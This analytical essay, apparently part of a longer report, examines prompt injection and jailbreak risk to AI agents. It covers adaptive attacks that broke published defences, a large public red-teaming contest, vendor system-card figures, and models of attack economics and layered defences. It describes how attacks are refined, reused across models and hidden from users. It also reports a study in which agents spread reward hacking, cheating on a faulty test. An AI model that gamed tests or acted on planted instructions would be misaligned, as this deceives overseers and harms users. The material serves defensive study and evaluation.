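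Even careful testers can end up with weak attacks, because they often reuse ones that researchers published to break earlier models. Developers often train their defences on similar examples. As Google wrote in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. In one of Google's tests, a second model writes the injections and improves them using a score from the system under attack.

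An adaptive attacker knows the defence and revises the attack until it works. Cryptographers have long assumed this kind of opponent when they evaluate a cipher.

### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied this standard to 12 published defences. Some guard against planted instructions, and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations.

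The study used four kinds of attacker. The first was a program that used the model's internal calculations to choose which words to change. The second was a language model that learned to write attacks by trial and error. The third was a search program that kept the most promising attacks and varied them. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online contest. For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to beat it.

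| Defence | Type | Attack success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Wording of the prompt | Over 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Wording of the prompt | 96% to 98% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Training | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
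| Data Sentinel | Hidden test of the incoming text | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Comparison of two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the attacks in AgentDojo's fixed set, and Meta-SecAlign let through about 2%. Meta-SecAlign's rise to 96% under adaptive attacks matters most for a developer choosing a defence, because it had looked like one of the best compromises between security and usefulness.

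People were the most effective attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants together succeeded in every scenario.

The researchers gave their attackers the advantage of plenty of computing power. Against detectors, they also gave the search program a confidence score after each try, which a criminal would usually not see. The StruQ attack only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, and getting an agent to send money may be harder. The tests also differed from one defence to the next, so the table can't be used to rank them. But attackers can do well without inside knowledge, since the search program reached 76% against MELON before the researchers gave it any information about the defence.

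Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, because detectors stop unsophisticated attacks. On training, they cite earlier research on image recognition, where models became meaningfully more robust only when the attacks kept adapting during training, and only against the kinds of attack used in that training.

### What developers and researchers have tried since

Large developers now train their models against attackers that adapt. Google DeepMind (2025) described training Gemini on injections from an automated attacker. OpenAI has built GPT-Red, a model that learned to attack other models through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another.

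Newer models still show a gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, at least for jailbreaks. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked. The strongest adaptive search got Opus 4.8 to comply with 11.5% of the requests. Three models judged the successes by majority vote. This is a weakness because Nasr and colleagues found that attacks can fool model judges too.

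Fixed tests have become more realistic. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long tasks in a computer terminal, such as fixing and deploying software, with instructions planted in the files and output the agents would read. Attack success ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. The average depended on the judging method: it was 19.6% when a language model judged the runs and 15.4% when software checked for specific signs of harm.

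The same study compared defences on a set of cases where attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time. Separate detector models reduced this only to about 44%. Warnings and rules in the agent's prompt reduced it to 14.3%, though some models then completed fewer tasks. This defence seems easy to add, but the attacks came from prepared templates, so the result may not hold against attackers who adapt. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching also rely on the wording of the prompt, and adaptive attackers raised the attack success rate against them from about 1% to over 95%.

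### A contest with 272,000 attempts

In the largest of these tests, human attackers targeted unmodified models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes took part in the project. The 464 contestants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a screen.

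Most scenarios required the attacker both to make the agent take a harmful action and to keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker wins if the assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The user would then see a normal reply and miss the deadline.

Every model failed at least some of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, at 0.5%. Claude and GPT models did notably better than the rest, including a version of SecAlign, which Meta had trained specifically to resist planted instructions. General ability did not predict robustness well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a hard science test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

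These percentages depend heavily on what the researchers counted as an attempt. Contestants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues counted every try, including those that contestants didn't submit.

| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Successes among all 271,588 tries | 3.2% |
| Successes among the 67,634 submissions | 12.8% |
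| Opus 4.5: successes among its tries | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.5: scenarios in which anyone succeeded | 35% (13 of 37) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: scenarios in which anyone succeeded | 100% (37 of 37) |

The success rates are also lower because an attack counts only if it stays hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, and the attack stayed hidden in roughly half of those cases. The other attacks can still harm the user, since mentioning a payment to a criminal afterwards doesn't undo the loss.

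Other features of the contest make its attack success rates higher than a criminal could expect. Contestants saw the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a criminal who plants a comment on a billing page knows neither. In Google's tests, the attacker doesn't know the conversation either, so one injection has to work across many conversations. Developers have also replaced most of the 13 models since the contest, and most of the 13 ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off.

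### What repeated attempts add up to

A low success rate protects an agent much less when the attacker can keep trying. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100 (1 − 0.99^100), and 99% in 500.

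Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test that measured success after different numbers of attempts, so we can check the formula against its results. The last column shows the success rates we would expect if attacks could work in only 63% of cases, with a 7.5% chance per attempt in those cases.

| Attempts | Measured for Opus 4.5 | If all attempts were independent | If only 63% of cases were vulnerable |
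|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The last column fits the measurements almost exactly. Other patterns could produce the same three numbers, but whenever some cases are much harder than others, repeated failures suggest that the attacker is facing a hard one, and further tries help less than the formula predicts. A user with a "hard" agent and task could be safe from an attacker who tries 100 times, but the test doesn't show whether those cases would also withstand a better attacker or a thousand tries.

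The published rate may also understate the risk, because attackers learn. In the contest, attackers needed about 200 tries for each success against Opus 4.5, a rate of 0.5%. But when the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, at least half worked again. A criminal could therefore practise on a private copy of an agent and send the victim only the finished attack, which would have perhaps a 50% chance of success, a hundred times the published rate. The chance would probably be lower in practice, because the victim's inbox would differ from the one the criminal practised on.

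An attack that works on one agent is also more likely to work on others. One contestant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

### What the developers' own figures count

Developers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The percentages look alike but often count different things.

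Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives attack success rates by number of attempts. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that no attack worked in 200 attempts when the agent was writing code in a restricted setting. But when the agent operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

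The May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8 covers 129 browser environments. According to VentureBeat, 31.5% of individual attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. With safeguards on and the model's reasoning turned off, none succeeded. The card also uses a stricter measure, which counts the environments in which at least one attempt succeeded. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 on attacks against agents. Mythos 5 also had the best result of any model to date on a Gray Swan prompt injection test.

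OpenAI reports the average share of attack attempts that succeed across its test environments. Its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to services such as email. By August, OpenAI was testing with attacks from GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Instructions planted in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often.

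OpenAI reported similar figures for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, in October. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). An agent that reads email and web pages faces mainly indirect attacks, so the 99.99% figure would mislead its user.

Opus 4.8's 0.5% and GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% come from tests with different attackers, tasks and safeguards, so a buyer can't use them to choose between the two companies.

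### Whether agents are becoming more robust

Comparisons over time are more informative when the same testers use the same method on successive models. Each row below is one such comparison, and the rows can't be compared with one another.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's adaptive attack on an email agent | Gemini 2.0: 99.8% | Gemini 2.5: 53.6% |
| Rerun of 2,679 successful attacks from the contest | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 45% | Gemini 3 Pro: 16% |
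| Anthropic's browser test without safeguards | Sonnet 4.6: 50.7% | Opus 4.8: 31.5% |
| OpenAI's indirect attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Sol: 2.87% |

All four results improved. The first, reported by SecurityWeek, is the best evidence that training helps against an attacker who adapts, because the attack kept adapting to each model. It still succeeded against the newer model more than half the time.

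The other rows are weaker evidence. Contestants had written the fixed list of attacks used on Gemini 3 Pro against other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the list was biased in Gemini 3 Pro's favour. Sonnet and Opus are different product lines, and Opus is larger and more expensive. OpenAI may have changed its attacks between August and October, in which case the difference of less than one percentage point could mean very little.

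Progress is also uneven between kinds of attack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its November models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which led the company to adjust what the models refuse. Jailbreaks come from the user, while planted instructions come from third parties, so this finding doesn't show that the models also became easier to hijack. Still, a buyer can't assume each new version is at least as robust as the last.

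### Trained resistance and enforced limits under pressure

All 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke depend on a model's judgement, either the agent's own or a detector's. But with enforced limits, such as CaMeL's fixed plans or a cap on payments, rewording an attack doesn't change what the software allows.

Suppose a criminal posts 100 versions of the planted comment on the power company's page, and an agent reads them all. If training leaves a 1% chance that each version works, and the attempts are independent, the criminal has a 63% chance of getting the card details. If the agent's software can pay only the saved account and has no way to send card details elsewhere, the chance of that theft is zero, however many versions the criminal posts. This is why Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that restrict agents' powers and keep untrusted text away from their decisions.

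An adaptive attacker would then stop trying to steal the card and look for harm the limits allow, such as an inflated bill, a fake invoice or, as Foerster and colleagues showed, a misleading button on a screen. Enforced limits therefore protect only against what the developer thought to forbid.

Limits that depend on a person's approval can also fail when attackers adapt. OpenAI checks data leaving ChatGPT, and Blockchain News reports that the check also covers its browser, research and app features. An attacker who can't get past this check can still try to make the request to send data look reasonable to the user.

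The software that enforces a limit can itself have faults. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes successful attacks on AI agents that four research teams reported within about ten days in July 2026. One attack worked through an agent's stored memory. The company Manifold Security found another, in which any extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

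Claude for Chrome was supposed to start certain built-in tasks only when the user clicked, but it didn't check that a click came from a person. Manifold rated the fault as high severity, and as critical for users who had let the agent act without asking. Better resistance to planted instructions wouldn't have helped, because the task appeared to come from the user. The attack required a hostile extension in the user's browser, so a web page alone could not have carried it out.

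Unlike a 1% failure rate, a fault like this may let the attack work every time, whatever its wording, until the developer repairs it. The repair should stop the attack altogether, whereas training usually leaves some wordings that still succeed.

### Whether it helps to make attacks more expensive

Developers reply that a defence can be worthwhile without being unbreakable. Google argues that its layers of protection for Gemini force attackers to use methods that require more resources or are easier to detect.

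Simple arithmetic partly supports this. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker spends *c* / *p* on average for each success. At a hypothetical $1 per attempt and the contest's success rates, that would be about $12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $200 for Opus 4.5. An attacker who makes $100 from each success would profit from attacking Gemini 2.5 Pro but lose money on Opus 4.5.

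The real cost of an attempt may be much lower, especially if software writes the attacks. The contest paid less than $5 in prize money per successful attack, but that doesn't accurately measure the contestants' costs, since many probably took part for practice or reputation.

Reusing an attack weakens the argument further. If the criminal spends $200 to find an attack on Opus 4.5 that then works half the time, each further victim costs only $2. The average cost over *k* victims is 200 / *k* + 2 dollars, so the criminal makes a small loss with two victims, at $102 each, but the attack is very profitable with 20, at $12 each.

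How quickly the developer blocks a successful attack therefore matters as much as how hard it is to find. Attackers may have to practise where the developer can see them, which gives the developer an advantage. In the contest's reruns, none of the successful attacks on Qwen3 VL, a model anyone can run privately, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. A criminal who wanted to beat either Claude model would probably have needed to send hundreds of failed attempts through Anthropic's service, and the company could have closed the account before the attack was used on anyone.

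## How losses and defence costs grow as agents multiply

An attack that loses money against one agent can be very profitable against ten thousand, so the number of agents a hostile page reaches matters to a criminal as much as the success rate does. Developers are trying to get more agents into use, which would increase that number.

### A break-even model

A simple model shows what growth in agents demands of each defence. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A hostile page pays for itself when

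*r* × *T* × *p* × *h* > *c*

The left side is what the page can expect to take over its lifetime, and the right side is what it costs the criminal.

| Term | Meaning | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Agent visits per hour | Growth in agents raises it; blocklists and search filters lower it |
| *T* | Hours the page stays online | Takedown lowers it |
| *p* | Chance that a visit deceives the agent | Training, screening and warnings lower it |
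| *h* | Loss per deceived agent | Payment caps and limits on tools lower it |
| *c* | Cost of putting up the page | Registration rules and higher domain prices raise it |

If *p* is 1% and *h* is $200, each visit earns the criminal $2 on average, so a page that costs $2 breaks even after one visit. If the page stays up for 20 hours, it breaks even when *r* is 0.05 visits per hour.

If agent traffic grows tenfold, the same page will get ten visits on average and bring in an expected $20, for a profit of $18. To bring the expected profit back to zero, defenders have to cut *T* from 20 hours to 2, *p* from 1% to 0.1%, or *h* from $200 to $20, or raise *c* from $2 to $20.

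Growth also makes each takedown more valuable. Removing this page ten hours earlier saves users an expected $1 at the old level of traffic and $10 at the new one. A takedown that costs $5 to arrange is therefore now worth doing for these savings alone.

### How fast agent traffic is growing

Agent traffic has recently grown almost that much in two months. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from HUMAN Security, which detects automated visitors to websites. In October 2026, agent requests to the sites it protects were 2.6 times September's level and roughly eight times August's. Much of the increase came from Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the US on 8 September. More than 10 million people had set it up by late October.

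Other measurements differ widely. DataDome, which also detects automated visitors, saw AI agent traffic rise by 41.5% in the third quarter (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). For agents that click links and fill in forms, HUMAN reported an annual rise of 7,851%, or about 80-fold (Fortune, 2026).

Growth rates this high usually start from a small base. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, found that 0.2% of 9.8 million website visitors over 30 days were agents browsing on a person's behalf. Excluding other bots, the share was about 1 in 300. Packer's company sells agent detection, so it had no commercial reason to understate the number.

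Because this share is small, tenfold growth in agents would affect the two attacks on the bill-paying agent very differently. The fake billing page deceives people as well as agents. If one of its 300 visitors is an agent, ten times as many agents would bring the total to 309, or 3% more, and the criminal's takings would hardly rise unless agents lost far more per visit than people do. The planted comment works only on agents, so its takings would rise tenfold. For now, growth in agents mainly makes it worthwhile to attempt attacks that previously had almost no targets.

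Many agent visits also give a criminal little chance to take a payment. In HUMAN's October data, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages and only 1.9% reached a checkout. Checkout requests roughly doubled that month, while total traffic rose 2.6 times. For a fake shop, growth in checkout requests is probably a better guide than growth in total traffic to how fast *r* is growing.

### Which tenfold change is attainable

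A criminal's average takings depend on the mean lifetime of phishing pages, so defenders could cut *T* tenfold by removing the longest-lived pages sooner. Half of the pages that Lee and colleagues followed were gone within six hours, so removing every page ten times as fast looks hopeless, but some pages lasted for weeks, which raised the mean to 54 hours. If those lifetimes have the lognormal shape that Moore and Clayton found in 2007, removing every page within about ten hours of its listing, as already happens with most, would cut the mean roughly tenfold.

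The remaining pages are hard to take down because they are on hosts and domains whose operators ignore complaints. The model also assumes that visits arrive at a steady rate, so it overstates how much takedown helps with links that agents open as soon as an email arrives.

Existing models already differ by this much in *p*. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attacks succeeded 17 times as often on the weakest model as on the strongest, so some users could cut *p* more than tenfold by switching models. Getting from 1% to 0.1% is harder, and no model in the contest reached 0.1%. For fake login pages, *p* starts much higher, at about 20% for the best model that Ahmed and colleagues tested. An attacker who adapts can also push *p* back up.

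The .cn registry raised *c* by far more than tenfold, and spammers moved to .ru. A price rise therefore has to cover every cheap domain ending and the services that give away subdomains. It would not deter the planted comment, which costs almost nothing to post. When *c* is close to zero, a tenfold cut in any other term still leaves the attack profitable.

A developer can cut *h* without waiting for anyone else. Suppose an update requires an agent to get its user's approval before paying a new recipient more than $20. The most the agent can lose in one unapproved payment immediately falls from $200 to $20. The developer would also have to cap the total, or a criminal could ask for ten payments of $20. Users would face more interruptions, and a payment cap doesn't prevent the theft of passwords or private files.

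The terms multiply, so defenders can reduce the criminal's takings tenfold by halving *T*, halving *p* and cutting *h* from $200 to $80. Each of those changes is much easier than cutting any single term tenfold.

If traffic then grew tenfold again, defenders would need another tenfold reduction. The exception is an enforced limit that makes a particular theft impossible, because *p* for that theft stays at zero however much traffic grows.

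### How much of the loss the criminal keeps

Criminals usually gain less than users lose, although the model treats the two amounts as equal. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, uses this gap to help explain why most people escape harm even though they ignore most security advice. A criminal has to find a target, deceive it and turn the result into money. The average gain, counting failed attempts, has to exceed the cost of all three steps.

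The hardest part of exploiting stolen bank passwords is getting the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit people to receive the stolen money and forward it in a way that banks can't reverse. Each recruit can be used for only one or two transfers. Herley reports that stolen bank details therefore sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. If the criminal in the model keeps only a tenth of each $200 loss, the criminal needs ten visits to the page to break even instead of one.

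Agents could make it easier for criminals to collect the money. An agent that pays a fake shop sends the money straight to the criminal's merchant account, and if it pays in cryptocurrency, no bank can reverse the transfer. Herley's figures also come from a smaller criminal economy. The most detailed study Herley cites estimated the revenue of all the world's spammers at tens of millions of dollars a year, while US victims of the investment sites linked to FUNNULL have reported losing more than $200 million.

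Herley also separates attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. Sending a phishing email to twice as many people costs very little more, but researching twice as many victims takes about twice the work. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that attacks requiring work on each victim reach only a tiny fraction of users, because criminals need victims worth far more than average. Such victims are rare; fewer than 2% of Americans, for example, have above-average wealth. Ordinary users may become less protected if criminals use AI agents to do the research, since a cheap enough attack is worth trying on them too.

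Defenders can exploit the same economics by wasting criminals' time. Herley suggests that banks create phantom accounts that yield nothing. Similarly, decoy agents could visit phishing pages and enter false details. If a page collected nine false sets of details for every real one, and the criminal spent $1 checking each set, every usable set would cost $10. A criminal whose software could check each set for a fraction of a cent would hardly be affected.

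### One working attack can reach every copy

An attack success rate of 1% can describe two different situations. If each agent has its own 1% chance of being fooled, a malicious page visited by 1,000 agents deceives about ten of them. If instead 1% of attacks work on every copy of a model and the rest work on none, one malicious page in 100 deceives all 1,000 visitors and the other 99 deceive nobody.

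The average is ten victims per page in both situations, but the second is much better for a criminal who can test attacks first, discard the 99 that fail and publish only the one that works. Real agents fall between the two, because a successful attack doesn't always work again, even on the same model.

The criminal also only has to publish the attack once. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, notes that one instruction planted in a shared page or document can affect every agent that later reads it.

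A few products now account for most agent traffic. In HUMAN Security's October data, Meta's Muse sent 59% of agent requests, and Meta and OpenAI together sent 89%. The company's *The CISO's Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* reports a similar concentration in 2025, in a wider count that included training crawlers, and calls it "both a governance lever and a single-point dependency". Meta could protect the agents behind most of these requests with one update, but a flaw in Muse would expose all of those agents.

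The leading product can change quickly. HUMAN Security measured Comet's share of agent traffic at 40.7% in August, still the largest of any product, and at 3.6% in October. A criminal who had spent months perfecting an attack on Comet would have lost most of their potential targets.

Financial trading shows what can happen when many agents read the same source. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, studied agents that trade shares based on news. They assumed an attacker who could only post in public. Fabricated news changed the agent's decision in 62% of tests, compared with 14% for planted instructions. On average, a successful post led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000.

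Writing a post takes the same effort whether one agent reads it or 10,000 do. Wang and Saxena tested individual decisions, mostly by a simple agent built on a small model, so they did not measure how far a crowd of agents would move a real market or how much an attacker could earn. In 2013, before such agents existed, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Within three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500 share index had lost an estimated $136 billion in value. No takedown process described so far would reliably have removed the post in time.

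Using a variety of models gives some protection, but the same attack can work on several of them. In the contest, Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios and on at least five models. Four of the groups each came from a single contestant. When contestants discovered such templates, successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply.

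### Whether more layers can keep up

Adding defences could keep pace with growth at a surprisingly low cost, if the defences fail independently. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers an attacker who has to get past *n* defences, each of which fails with probability *q*. The chance that at least one of *N* attempts beats them all is:

*L* = 1 − (1 − *q*^*n*)^*N*

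When *L* is small, it is approximately *N* × *q*^*n*. If each defence fails one time in ten, adding one defence offsets a tenfold increase in attempts, and adding two offsets a hundredfold increase.

The formula assumes that attacks and defences each succeed or fail independently, which they may not. Lohn notes that repeated copies of one attack tend either all to fail or all to succeed against a given target. Defences can also share a weakness. Three detectors built on similar language models may all miss the same well-written message, so together they may be little better than one. A takedown, a payment cap and a trained model fail for different reasons, so their failures are closer to independent.

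Lohn also considers an attacker who, after beating a defence once, can beat it every time, which weakens the result further. With two defences that each fail 5% of the time, this attacker fails about 38 times on average before getting through, compared with about 400 times for one who has to beat both at once.

Against such an attacker, the defender has to notice the attempts. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences, each taking about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each attempt. The chance that any attacker gets through is below 5%. Doubling the detection rate reduces that chance to about one in 100 million. Few agents could run 15 separate defences and remain useful, but the example shows how much a developer gains from detecting even a small share of failed attempts.

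### Old agents and weak registrars

Agents also differ in how easily attackers can deceive them, and some users will keep old or cheap ones. Suppose 90% of visits to a page come from agents as robust as the best model in the contest (*p* = 0.5%) and 10% from agents as weak as the worst (*p* = 8.5%). The average *p* is then 1.3%, and the weak agents account for about two-thirds of the losses. If the developers of the strong agents made them impossible to deceive, the average would fall only to 0.85%. Replacing the weak agents with strong ones would lower it to 0.5%.

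The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on everyone's combined effort, on the least effort anyone makes, or on the most effort anyone makes. Defences for agents include all three kinds.

| Protection depends on | Where this applies | What growth does |
|---|---|---|
| Combined effort | A page that attacks every visitor | The criminal's takings rise with traffic and depend on the average agent |
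| The weakest participant | Registrars; agents that pass work along a chain | Each new participant may be the weak one |
| The best defender | Removal of a page | One takedown protects more visitors at the same cost |

Registrars are only as effective against crime as their weakest member, because a criminal needs only one that doesn't vet its customers. The same can be true of agents that work together. If five agents handle a task in turn, each with an independent 1% chance of being deceived, and one deceived agent is enough to spoil the result, the task fails 4.9% of the time.

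Whether a page is removed depends on the best defender, so everyone has a reason to wait for someone else to do it, which Varian calls free riding. A takedown might cost $5 and save all agents' users a total of $6. If Meta's users received 59% of that benefit, in line with Muse's share of traffic, they would save $3.54, too little to justify the cost to Meta alone. After tenfold growth, they would save about $35. Growth and concentration could therefore give one large developer enough reason to pay for takedowns that also protect its rivals' users, provided it cares about its own users' losses.

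### When agents read one another's work

The model includes only agents that visit the hostile page, but an agent can pass on what it read there to other agents. Deng and colleagues point out that agents may also share memory, such as a company's knowledge base, so one false entry can influence many later tasks. Anthropic thinks interactions between agents could outnumber those involving people before anyone understands how to make them go well.

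If each deceived agent deceives *m* others on average, and *m* is below 1, one successful visit leads to 1 / (1 − *m*) deceived agents in total. With *m* at 0.5, losses double. If *m* is 1 or more, the deception can keep spreading until no susceptible agents are left. Taking down the original page won't stop it, because the deception now passes from agent to agent.

Nobody has measured *m* for web attacks on working agents, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that cheating can spread in this way. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all using the same OpenAI model. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round.

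On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

Catching the cheat was less effective than warning about it. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the shared record then cheated too. If agents respond to scams in the same way, a shared record should leave out the hostile text instead of keeping it labelled "rejected".

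The study did not test attacks, and agents may be less willing to copy a planted instruction, which works against their task, than a cheat that helps them pass their test. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat, which suggests that *m* depends heavily on the model.

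### What each side pays as traffic grows

The cost of takedown grows with the number of hostile pages. If pages become profitable, criminals will put up more of them until each gets only enough visits to break even. In the model, ten times the visits would eventually support about ten times the pages, and takedown companies would have ten times as many to remove.

Training a model costs roughly the same however many people use it, but the developer pays for screening on every page the agent reads. Khodayari and Acharya found planted instructions on about eight web pages in a million. With *p* at 1% and *h* at $200, the expected loss from reading a random page would be $0.000016, so screening it would have to cost less than that to pay for itself. The risk is higher in email and search results, where criminals can target agents directly. A developer could run the most expensive checks only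 just before a payment. In HUMAN's October data, that would mean checking about one request in 50, but these checks would miss data thefts that happen earlier.

Companies on both sides publish little about what they spend. One of the few figures available is the $40,000 prize fund for the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, which produced 8,648 successful attacks for developers to learn from. Divided among 10 million Muse users, that would be 0.4 cents each. Divided among the 1.5 million phishing domains that Interisle counted in a year, it would be less than 3 cents each, too little to pay someone to write one email to a registrar. But the prize fund leaves out staff and computing costs, and finding a weakness doesn't repair it, while a takedown removes a real threat. The comparison therefore shows how the two costs scale, but not which spending prevents more harm.

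Automation should make both takedown and attack cheaper. If software lets defenders remove pages ten times as fast and lets criminals build them for a tenth of the cost, the two changes cancel out in the model. Lohn finds that attackers who try repeatedly still gain when both sides speed up equally, because each attempt is as likely to succeed as before and they can fit in more attempts. A few extra independent defences would offset that gain.

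Some costs don't fall with automation. A criminal whose software designs a fake shop for free still has to pay for the domain and any adverts, so those expenses will make up a larger share of *c* as the other costs shrink. Automation doesn't remove all of the defenders' work either, because someone has to check that a faster takedown system isn't deleting legitimate websites.
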